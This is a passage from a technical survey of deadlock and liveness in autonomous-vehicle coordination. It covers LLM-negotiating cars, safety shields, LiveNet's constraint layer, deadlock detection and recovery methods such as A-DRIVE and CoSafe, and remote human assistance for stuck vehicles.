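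An acyclic order does not guarantee that every car gets through. A learned policy that is allowed to serve no cars can leave them all at their stop lines, so the manager should not offer that option while a car is waiting. A policy trained to minimise average delay might also repeatedly pass over one car on a quiet side road. The batch policy's locking rule could prevent this by limiting which cars the learned policy may choose.

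### Cars that negotiate through language models

In *CoLMDriver* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), cars resolve conflicts by exchanging messages in ordinary language written by a large language model.

1. Cars broadcast their planned paths, and those that may soon conflict form a group.
2. The cars in the group take turns to send a message. It can state what the car will do, make a request or answer one.
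3. An evaluator program converts the messages into driving intentions, and each car's planner turns its intention into a path.
4. The evaluator scores the paths for safety and efficiency. A language model scores whether every car is willing to carry out the plan.
5. If a score is too low, the evaluator sends criticism to the cars and they negotiate again. Otherwise, they follow the plan.

The tests ran in CARLA on 92 tasks with two to eight cars. Route completion is the share of the planned distance that the cars covered. The infraction score starts at 1 and falls with each collision. A task succeeds only if the cars get full marks on both. The table shows the results when parts of the system were left out.

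| Version | Route completion | Infraction score | Successful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negotiation | 96.4% | 0.485 | 13% |
| Negotiation without groups | 10.4% | 0.935 | 0% |
| Negotiation in groups | 95.2% | 0.784 | 65% |
| Full system | 94.1% | 0.903 | 80% |

Without negotiation, the cars kept moving but often collided. When they negotiated without first forming groups, they kept stopping and covered only a tenth of the distance. Negotiation without groups had the best infraction score, so it would have ranked first in a test that counted only collisions.

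When two cars driven by LMDrive, a language-model driver that does not negotiate, came close to each other, each gave way and neither moved on. At intersections, LMDrive covered 58% of the distance and succeeded in 17% of tasks. CoLMDriver and a simple rule-based controller each succeeded in 72%, but the rule-based controller covered more of the distance (96% against 89%). CoLMDriver's overall advantage over the rule-based controller came mainly from lane changes.

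Negotiation can itself reach a deadlock. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CoLMIN*, describe a car turning left and another going straight, each of which keeps proposing that the other yield. Their system has the language model propose several joint plans in each round instead of one. It gives each plan the score

0.5 × safety + 0.2 × efficiency + 0.3 × consensus,

and accepts a plan that reaches 0.85. After three rounds without one, it uses the best plan so far.

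The cars may remain at a standstill even after this limit ends the negotiation. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a plan in which every car waits could get full marks for safety and consensus and none for efficiency, for a total of 0.8. That total is too low for immediate acceptance, but the plan could still be the best available after three rounds. The cars would then stay where they were and might negotiate the same plan again.

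CoLMIN succeeded in 78% of intersection tasks and CoLMDriver in 72%. With pedestrians and cyclists present, the rates were 53% and 44%. Collisions and unfinished routes both count as failures, so these rates do not show how many failures were deadlocks. Neither paper proves that the cars make progress. A fixed tie-break, such as letting the car with the lowest identity number go first when negotiation fails, could support a proof, but the proof would depend on that rule, not on the language model.

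### Shields for safety and progress

A shield is a program that checks each action a policy proposes and replaces any that breaks a rule. Its guarantee holds even if the policy is poorly trained. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt and Larsen (2024) gave each agent its own shield and proved that the shields together enforce a safety rule for the whole group. In their case studies, this cut the computing time from hours to seconds.

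A shield that only prevents collisions can cause a deadlock. Suppose two cars are waiting at their stop lines, and each car's shield has to allow for the other car setting off. Each shield replaces "go" with "wait" at every step, so neither car moves even if both policies keep choosing to go.

*Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Learning for Dynamic Network Bridging* (2024) describes agents that block one another in this way. Its method keeps the safety filters on during training and tells agents when a filter has intervened, so that they can learn to find another path. A car that has to stay in its lane has fewer alternative paths. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) warns that a strict shield may leave a system that can deadlock. In that kind of model, a deadlock is a state with no permitted action, but the two cars above are always permitted to wait.

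LiveNet, by Gouru, Lakkoju and colleagues (2024), adds a constraint meant to keep robots moving. A neural network proposes a steering and acceleration command, and a final layer makes the smallest change that satisfies the constraints. One constraint prevents collisions. The other compares the times at which two robots would reach the point where their paths cross:

*b* = *t*<sub>later</sub> − *t*<sub>earlier</sub> ≥ 0.

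If one robot is due at the intersection in 3.0 seconds and the other in 3.2, the constraint keeps the first one ahead. The network learns how quickly that lead is allowed to shrink.

The researchers state a theorem that these constraints guarantee liveness. The proof relies on the constraint layer, whatever the network has learned, and requires the functions controlling how strictly the layer applies the constraints to be smooth enough. But the constraints preserve only the order of arrival. If both robots slowed to a stop while keeping the same ratio of speeds, the difference between their arrival times would grow and the constraints would still hold. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that every robot gets through, because the learned commands still have to keep the robots moving.

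In simulations of two small robots, LiveNet had no deadlocks or collisions in 50 runs at a doorway and 50 at an intersection, while a controller with only collision constraints deadlocked every time. The travel times hardly varied, so each set of 50 runs was probably close to one run repeated. LiveNet succeeded in 25 of 28 variations of the doorway test, compared with 16 for a hand-tuned controller that also had a liveness constraint. *LIVEPOINT* (2025), a related approach, checks for a possible deadlock before each movement and, if it finds one, changes the robots' speeds as little as possible to avoid it.

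A shield based on a fixed passing order could give a stronger guarantee. It would use Gregoire's braking rule to prevent collisions and would also make the first car in the order accelerate if it had not left within, say, five seconds. In the earlier example, four cars with no more than 36 metres to go all left within 26 seconds. Allowing each car five seconds of hesitation would raise that limit to 46 seconds. The proof would rest on the shield, so the policy could choose any action within those limits.

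### Proving something about the network itself

Formal verification would mean proving that the trained network behaves correctly for every input in a given range. To rule out deadlock, the proof would have to show that when copies of the network drive all the cars, each car leaves in finite time from every permitted starting position. It would have to cover sequences of decisions, not just single ones, because each car's action changes what the others do next. The proof would need a quantity that keeps falling until every car has left, as in Hult and colleagues' proof, or an exhaustive search like the one Zheng and colleagues ran on their message protocol.

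Small networks are the most promising candidates for a proof. Judging by their layer sizes, the two networks that control the cars in MAPS have about 72,000 weights in total. Gigaflow's policy has six million, and the language model in CoLMDriver has about three billion. Even for MAPS, a proof would cover only the simulated cars, which move more simply than real ones.

No purely learned driver appears to have been proven deadlock-free, although a proof may exist for some small network. The drivers described here have only test results to support them, and LiveNet's theorem depends on a hand-written constraint. An operator using a learned driver without a shield or a fixed order therefore needs another way to handle deadlocks, such as CoSafe's intervention from outside the policy.

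## Detecting and breaking a deadlock in traffic

Cars can get stuck even under a controller with a proof of liveness, because the proof assumes that the cars work, messages arrive and drivers follow the rules. If a late car enters a zone out of turn, or a human driver ignores a signal, the cars may block one another in a way the controller has no rule for.

A recovery system has to recognise the deadlock, choose a car to move and keep the others out of its way. If the deadlock was caused by a failed radio link or intersection manager, the system may have to do this without it.

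### Rings that can free themselves

Cars blocking one another in a ring may still have room to creep forward, in which case they are not deadlocked. Zhejiang University's *Intersection deadlock identification method for mixed autonomous vehicles flow*, a patent granted in 2024, describes a test that accounts for this. Automated cars report their position, speed and steering angle. The system has only positions for human-driven cars, so it estimates their steering with a Kalman filter.

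The test uses a blockage graph, which is a kind of wait-for graph. An arrow runs from car A to car B if B is standing on the path A would follow with its front wheels at their current angle. If the graph has a cycle, the system checks whether the cars could free themselves.

1. It picks any car in the ring and calculates how far that car has to travel to get past the one blocking it.
2. It calculates how far the blocking car would have to move forward to make this possible.
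3. It repeats the calculation for each car round the ring until it comes back to the starting car. The result is the distance that the starting car would have to move to make its own escape possible.
4. It compares this distance with the free road in front of the starting car. If the car needs more road than it has, the ring is a deadlock.

Suppose the four cars have stopped in a ring and the northbound car has 1 metre of free road ahead. The eastbound car can go only if the northbound car moves its rear out of the way. If that takes 2 metres, the cars are deadlocked, but if it takes half a metre, the northbound car can creep forward and let the eastbound car out, and the rest can follow. A simple wait-for graph would show the same cycle in both cases.

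The patent calls this kind of deadlock weak, because the test holds the steering fixed. An automated car may be able to end a weak deadlock by turning its wheels and driving round the car in front. The deadlock is strong if no choice of steering by the automated cars would free any of them. To find out, the system divides each automated car's steering range into intervals in which the same cars block it, then builds a graph for every combination of intervals. Four automated cars with three intervals each give 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 graphs. A single graph without a deadlock reveals a way out. (One clause in the patent's claims counts the deadlock as strong if any one graph is deadlocked, which contradicts the rest of the document.)

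Cars can sometimes escape even a strong deadlock, because the test considers only forward movement and treats human drivers' steering as fixed. An automated car might back out if the road behind it is clear, or a human driver might steer away. *Deadlock detection, cooperative avoidance and recovery protocol for mixed autonomous vehicles* (2024) uses the same two categories and breaks deadlocks by rerouting cars or moving them backward and then forward. In CARLA, the method detected deadlocks 13 seconds before they formed and took about 6 seconds to break existing ones. Avoiding deadlocks raised throughput by 35.7%, and recovery raised it by another 18%. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 130 metres in 13 seconds, so with that much warning it may still be able to stop before the intersection.

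A car that leaves its normal path also needs a planner that can find a way out. *Don't Get Stuck* (Baldini, Tariq and colleagues, 2024) combines a path search, a sampling-based form of MPC, and a logical formula that expresses the goal of escaping the deadlock and the constraints on the car.

### Choosing which car backs up

Reversing is slow and sometimes impossible, so it matters which car reverses. *A-DRIVE* lets the cars decide this among themselves. Each car that is waiting or crossing uses its map, its sensors and messages from other cars to check whether they are all waiting for one another. The check uses the cars' positions, states and waiting times, without searching for cycles in a graph.

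When the cars detect a deadlock, they apply three rules:

- A car that registers its own position as inside the intersection has priority over one that registers its position as outside.
- If all the cars register as inside, the one with the highest cost of backing up has priority.
- If all the cars register as outside, random numbers decide.

The inside-or-outside rule works even when a car is wrong about its position. In the earlier example, a positioning error left a car past its stop line. That car registers as outside, so it has to back up for the oncoming car, which is already crossing. If a braking fault had instead carried it over the line and it knew its true position, both cars would register as inside, and the cost would determine which one has to back up.

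The cost of backing up is

*χ* = *sD* + *tN*,

where *D* is the distance to a passing place or the entrance, *N* is the number of cars following within radio range, and *s* and *t* are weights. For example, let each metre count as 1 and each following car as 20. Car A is 30 metres from a passing place and has two cars behind it, so its cost is 30 + 40 = 70. Car B is 40 metres from one and has nobody behind it, so its cost is 40. Car B backs up, although it has further to go, because car A could not reverse until its followers did.

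If the deadlock includes a human-driven or unconnected vehicle, the cars switch to a version that uses only their sensors. They do the same if one car's messages repeatedly fail to arrive. Sensors cannot count a whole queue, so *N* becomes 1 if there is any car behind and 0 if there is none. Each car then waits for a time

*Δ* = *aχ* + *R*

before it backs up, where *a* is a scale factor and *R* is a random time. Cars that can back up easily therefore start sooner. If *a* is 0.2 seconds, car B starts after 8 seconds plus its random time. Car A's cost is now 30 + 20 = 50, so it would start after 10 seconds plus its own. If car B reverses at 2 metres per second, it needs another 20 seconds to reach the passing place, so recovery takes nearly half a minute.

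The paper reports the delay to each trip rather than the time needed to break a deadlock. The researchers simulated two-way traffic on a two-lane road with one lane closed, varying the traffic from 200 to 800 vehicles per hour in each direction and the closed section from 10 to 100 metres long. They compared A-DRIVE with a rule that always made cars from one direction back up, even when those cars had almost reached the far end.

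The two methods performed similarly in light traffic. In heavier traffic and on longer closed sections, A-DRIVE gave shorter delays, including in the worst case. The fixed rule was easy to beat because it sometimes made the same car back up several times. The tests also covered only a single-track road, where one car backing up is enough to break a deadlock, so they provide little evidence about deadlocked rings of four cars. The researchers assumed that passing places would always have room.

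### Changing the order before the cars stop

No car has to reverse if the cars detect the ring while they can still change their order. Khayatian, Mehrabian and colleagues make this check part of normal driving in *Cooperative Driving of Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) Rules*. RSS is a set of rules from researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye that specifies how much distance a car must keep so that it could not be blamed for a collision. The original rules measure distance along and across a lane, which is hard to do where paths cross. Khayatian and colleagues instead calculate conflict zones from the cars' planned paths.

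The car due to reach a zone first normally has priority. Unless that car is certain to clear the zone, the second car must stay far enough back to stop if the first brakes inside it. The required distance is the one Gregoire's braking rule sets before a car may accelerate, with the longest message delay in place of the time step, plus half the combined length of the two cars, because distances are measured from the cars' centres. For 5-metre cars at 10 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds, acceleration of 5 m/s² and braking of 8 m/s², this gives 2 + 0.1 + 7.6 + 5 = 14.7 metres.

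These distances prevent collisions, but they can leave every car yielding to another. The cars therefore run a deadlock check every tenth of a second.

1. Each car broadcasts its position, speed and planned path, and works out which other cars it conflicts with.
2. It broadcasts a partial graph of those conflicts, with an arrow from each yielding car to the car it yields to.
3. It combines the partial graphs from all the cars into a complete graph and searches for cycles.
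4. If it finds a cycle, it makes one car in the cycle the leader and has the others yield to it. The leader is the car with the earliest average arrival time at its conflict zones, and the lower identity number breaks a tie.
5. It repeats step 4 until no cycles remain.

A leader yields to nobody, so it cannot be part of another cycle, and the process has to end. (The paper describes step 4 as reversing the arrows that point to the leader. Given the direction of its arrows, the ones that need reversing are those that point away from it.)

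Cars take time to change speed, so the same cycle may reappear at the next check. Khayatian and colleagues argue that the cars will then choose the same leader, because the others slow down to yield and the leader does not. In a demonstration, four cars approached an intersection at the same speed and distance, all turning left. They slowed to a halt and stayed there without the check, but when it was used, all four were travelling at their desired speed of 10 metres per second after seven seconds.

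This method works best while the deadlock is still forming. It calculates arrival time by dividing distance by speed, which gives no usable answer for a car that has stopped short of a zone. If four cars are already stopped in the four quarters, making one of them the leader does not remove the car in front of it. The method also assumes that messages arrive within a tenth of a second. Khayatian and colleagues leave longer delays, failed radios and deliberately false position reports to future work, so the fault that caused a deadlock could also disable the check.

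### Taking over from the roadside

CoSafe, developed by Wang and colleagues, uses a roadside computer to detect and break deadlocks. The computer also checks for likely collisions, missed stop signals and cars that have stalled for no good reason, and it takes over only the cars it classifies as unsafe. It works without details of their driving software, so it could coordinate cars from different companies. However, the cars must send it their sensor data and planned paths, and follow any path it sends back.

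Its deadlock test has three steps.

1. **Stall test.** A road user has stalled if its speed has stayed below 0.1 metres per second throughout a recent period and it was not in the area controlled by a red light or stop sign.
2. **Path corridors.** The system predicts the strip of road that each road user will cover in the next three seconds. For a stopped car, it uses the corridor it calculated just before the stop, for the same reason that *STCLocker* uses a car's earlier motion.
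3. **Cycle search.** The system draws an arrow from each stalled road user to every other road user whose corridor overlaps its own. It then searches for cycles and flags the automated cars in them.

The graph includes human-driven vehicles, but CoSafe cannot control them, so it looks for paths that would free the flagged cars while all other vehicles continue as predicted.

1. It draws up a list of candidate paths for each flagged car. A neural network adapts them from examples of expert driving. The list always includes braking to a stop.
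2. It removes paths that leave the road or would hit a vehicle or person it does not control.
3. For each pair of flagged cars whose best paths cross, it gives priority to the car that would reach the shared area first. It remembers this decision in later steps so that the cars do not keep swapping roles.
4. It chooses one path for each car, looking for the lowest total cost among combinations that contain no conflicts and respect the remembered decisions. Paths cost more if they depart from the car's route or pass close to others.

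The system chooses the paths jointly because a good path for one car may block another. Four cars with five candidate paths each have 5<sup>4</sup> = 625 combinations. The system builds combinations one car at a time and abandons any that already score worse than the best one found. A full intervention takes about 80 milliseconds on average.

The remembered decisions could form a ring, because the system makes them one pair at a time. With four cars at their stop lines, this rule would give each car priority in the zone it reaches first. That order caused the deadlock in the scheduling example. The joint search can still avoid a deadlock by sending one car through while the others brake.

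The search starts with a fallback in which all the flagged cars brake, so it always has a solution. If the cars have already stopped, however, braking leaves them deadlocked. The search penalizes braking more than any other path, so it moves a car when it can. But none of the candidate paths involve reversing, so it cannot free cars that have stopped too close together to go forward.

### How many deadlocks CoSafe prevented

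Wang and colleagues tested CoSafe in CARLA with seven driving systems on 46 routes. Each route had two to eight automated cars, along with other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. CoSafe raised the driving score by an average of 70.03% and reduced violations by 87.80%. The driving score combines the distance covered with a penalty for infractions.

It also identified unsafe cars with an F<sub>3</sub> score of 0.930, which gives more weight to catching violations than to avoiding false alarms. On average, the system intervened before 94% of violations, and 84% of its interventions were necessary. These figures cover all four hazards, so they do not measure the accuracy of the deadlock test alone.

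About three-quarters of the original violations were collisions. Deadlocks fell by less than the overall figure, from 56 to 18, or 67.86%.

| Driving system | Deadlocks without CoSafe | Deadlocks with CoSafe | Collisions without CoSafe | Collisions with CoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 4 | 1 | 21 | 2 |
| UniAD | 9 | 2 | 142 | 12 |
| VAD | 1 | 5 | 133 | 6 |
| LMDrive | 10 | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| CoDriving | 4 | 3 | 40 | 1 |
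| CoLMDriver | 7 | 1 | 18 | 6 |
| Autoware | 21 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Autoware accounts for almost half of the reduction in deadlocks, but VAD had more deadlocks with CoSafe than without it. The researchers explain that some cars were already too close together for any forward path to work, so the system made them all brake. This often turned an imminent collision into a standstill, which is better for the passengers but leaves the road blocked.

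The effect was stronger with ARGUS, an earlier safety system that takes over each car separately. In tests with three driving systems (TCP, UniAD and VAD), ARGUS greatly reduced collisions but increased deadlocks from 14 to 40. CoSafe reduced them to 8.

The researchers also changed parts of CoSafe and disrupted its messages, using only TCP.

| Version or condition | Deadlocks | Collisions | Driving score |
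|---|---|---|---|
| TCP without CoSafe | 4 | 21 | 71.35 |
| Full CoSafe | 1 | 2 | 92.42 |
| No information from the cars | 5 | 14 | 78.42 |
| No deadlock or stall test | 9 | 2 | 84.28 |
| Best path for each car separately | 1 | 82 | 57.25 |
| Priority by expected arrival | 2 | 18 | 82.96 |
| Random pauses | 8 | 26 | 71.78 |
| Messages delayed by 250 ms | 1 | 5 | 90.03 |
| Messages delayed by 500 ms | 3 | 6 | 83.05 |
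| 30% of messages lost | 2 | 3 | 90.27 |

Without the deadlock and stall tests, CoSafe prevented just as many collisions but produced more than twice as many deadlocks as TCP on its own. A shield that only prevents collisions has the same weakness. Choosing each car's path separately resulted in only one deadlock but 82 collisions. The smaller differences, such as one deadlock versus two, are too small to mean much.

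CoSafe still performed well when 30% of its messages were lost, probably because it sends new ones at every step. If losses are independent, the chance of losing three in a row is 0.3³, or 2.7%. The test disrupted only messages from the roadside to the cars. A car that received nothing followed its own plan, so during a long outage, deadlocked cars would go back to the plans that had trapped them.

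In another test, where the cars on each route ran a mixture of TCP, LMDrive and UniAD, CoSafe reduced deadlocks from 6 to 2. This is useful evidence for roads shared by cars from several companies, although all the simulated cars followed instructions from the same computer.

### Queues that look like deadlocks

A false alarm can cause problems. For example, a car might reverse towards the car behind it or pull out of a queue that was about to move.

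Cars waiting at a red light can cause false alarms because they are stationary and their paths overlap. CoSafe ignores cars in the area controlled by the signal, but a long queue can extend beyond it. As Wang and colleagues define the test, two stopped cars beyond that area could each have an arrow to the other and count as deadlocked, because if the rear car's corridor overlaps the front car's, the front car's also overlaps the rear car's. The same could happen in a queue for a full exit road.

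The blockage graph avoids this mistake because its arrows have a direction. Only the front car is standing on the other car's track, so the graph has one arrow and no cycle. CoSafe could get the same result by deleting any arrow from a car to one behind it in the same lane. But without the list of reservations, it would then miss the two-car deadlock in which the front car is waiting for road that the rear car has reserved.

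A longer stall test would reduce false alarms but delay recovery from every real deadlock. If pedestrians hold up two cars for 15 seconds, a 10-second test could flag the cars as deadlocked, while a 20-second test would not. In a real deadlock, the 20-second test would leave the cars standing for an extra 10 seconds.

### Two cars that try to recover at once

Recovery can also fail because more than one car moves. If two cars meet on a single-track road and both reverse, each then finds the road clear and drives back in, so the deadlock becomes a livelock. If two cars at an intersection both move forward, they could collide or block each other again further in.

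The random time in A-DRIVE's sensor-based version is meant to separate cars with equal costs. Suppose each car's random time is between 0 and *M* seconds, and a car needs *δ* seconds to notice that the other has started. The chance that both start is

1 − (1 − *δ*/*M*)².

If *δ* is half a second and *M* is one second, the chance of failure is 75%. Raising *M* to five seconds reduces it to 19%, and the chance of three failures in a row to below 1%. However, the first car's random wait then averages 1.7 seconds instead of 0.3.

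If the cars can communicate, choosing one to go first works better than relying on random pauses. In the CoSafe tests, random pauses left eight deadlocks, while giving priority by expected arrival time left two. As with a change of passing order, the chosen car should move only after the others have confirmed that they will wait. The extra messages add a small delay for cars that have already stopped.

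### Help from remote workers

If cars cannot free themselves, a person may need to help. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and six other companies described their remote staff in response to questions from US Senator Edward Markey. In most of these fleets, remote workers can advise a vehicle but cannot drive it, and the vehicle's software may reject the advice. Motional gives the example of a worker suggesting two lane changes to get a car past a blocked pick-up area.

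Tesla allows its staff to do more. They can nudge a car a short distance forward or backward, which could be enough to open a ring of blocked cars. As a last resort, they can drive it directly. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

A remote worker can break a tie that the cars' rules cannot, but may be advising only one of the cars. At Waymo, each request goes to an available worker with the right training. Two workers could therefore be advising two cars in the same deadlock, and would have to coordinate to avoid sending both forward. If the cars belonged to different companies, the workers would have to coordinate across those companies.

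Staffing also limits how many cars can get help at once. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 workers are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That ratio can work when requests are short and spread out, but not when hundreds of cars need help at the same time, as in the San Francisco power cut. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so cars there need to ask for help less often.

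Remote advice can also be wrong. Senator Markey's office (2026) reported that every company claimed its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but that a federal investigation of a Waymo incident cast doubt on this. None of the companies disclosed how often remote workers intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), so how often they break deadlocks is unknown.

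Remote help also depends on a working connection. If a Motional car loses its link while a worker is helping it, the car stops in a safe position, moving to one first if necessary. That protects the passengers but would not free a car stuck in a ring of deadlocked vehicles. When remote advice does not solve the problem, the company may send someone to the car.
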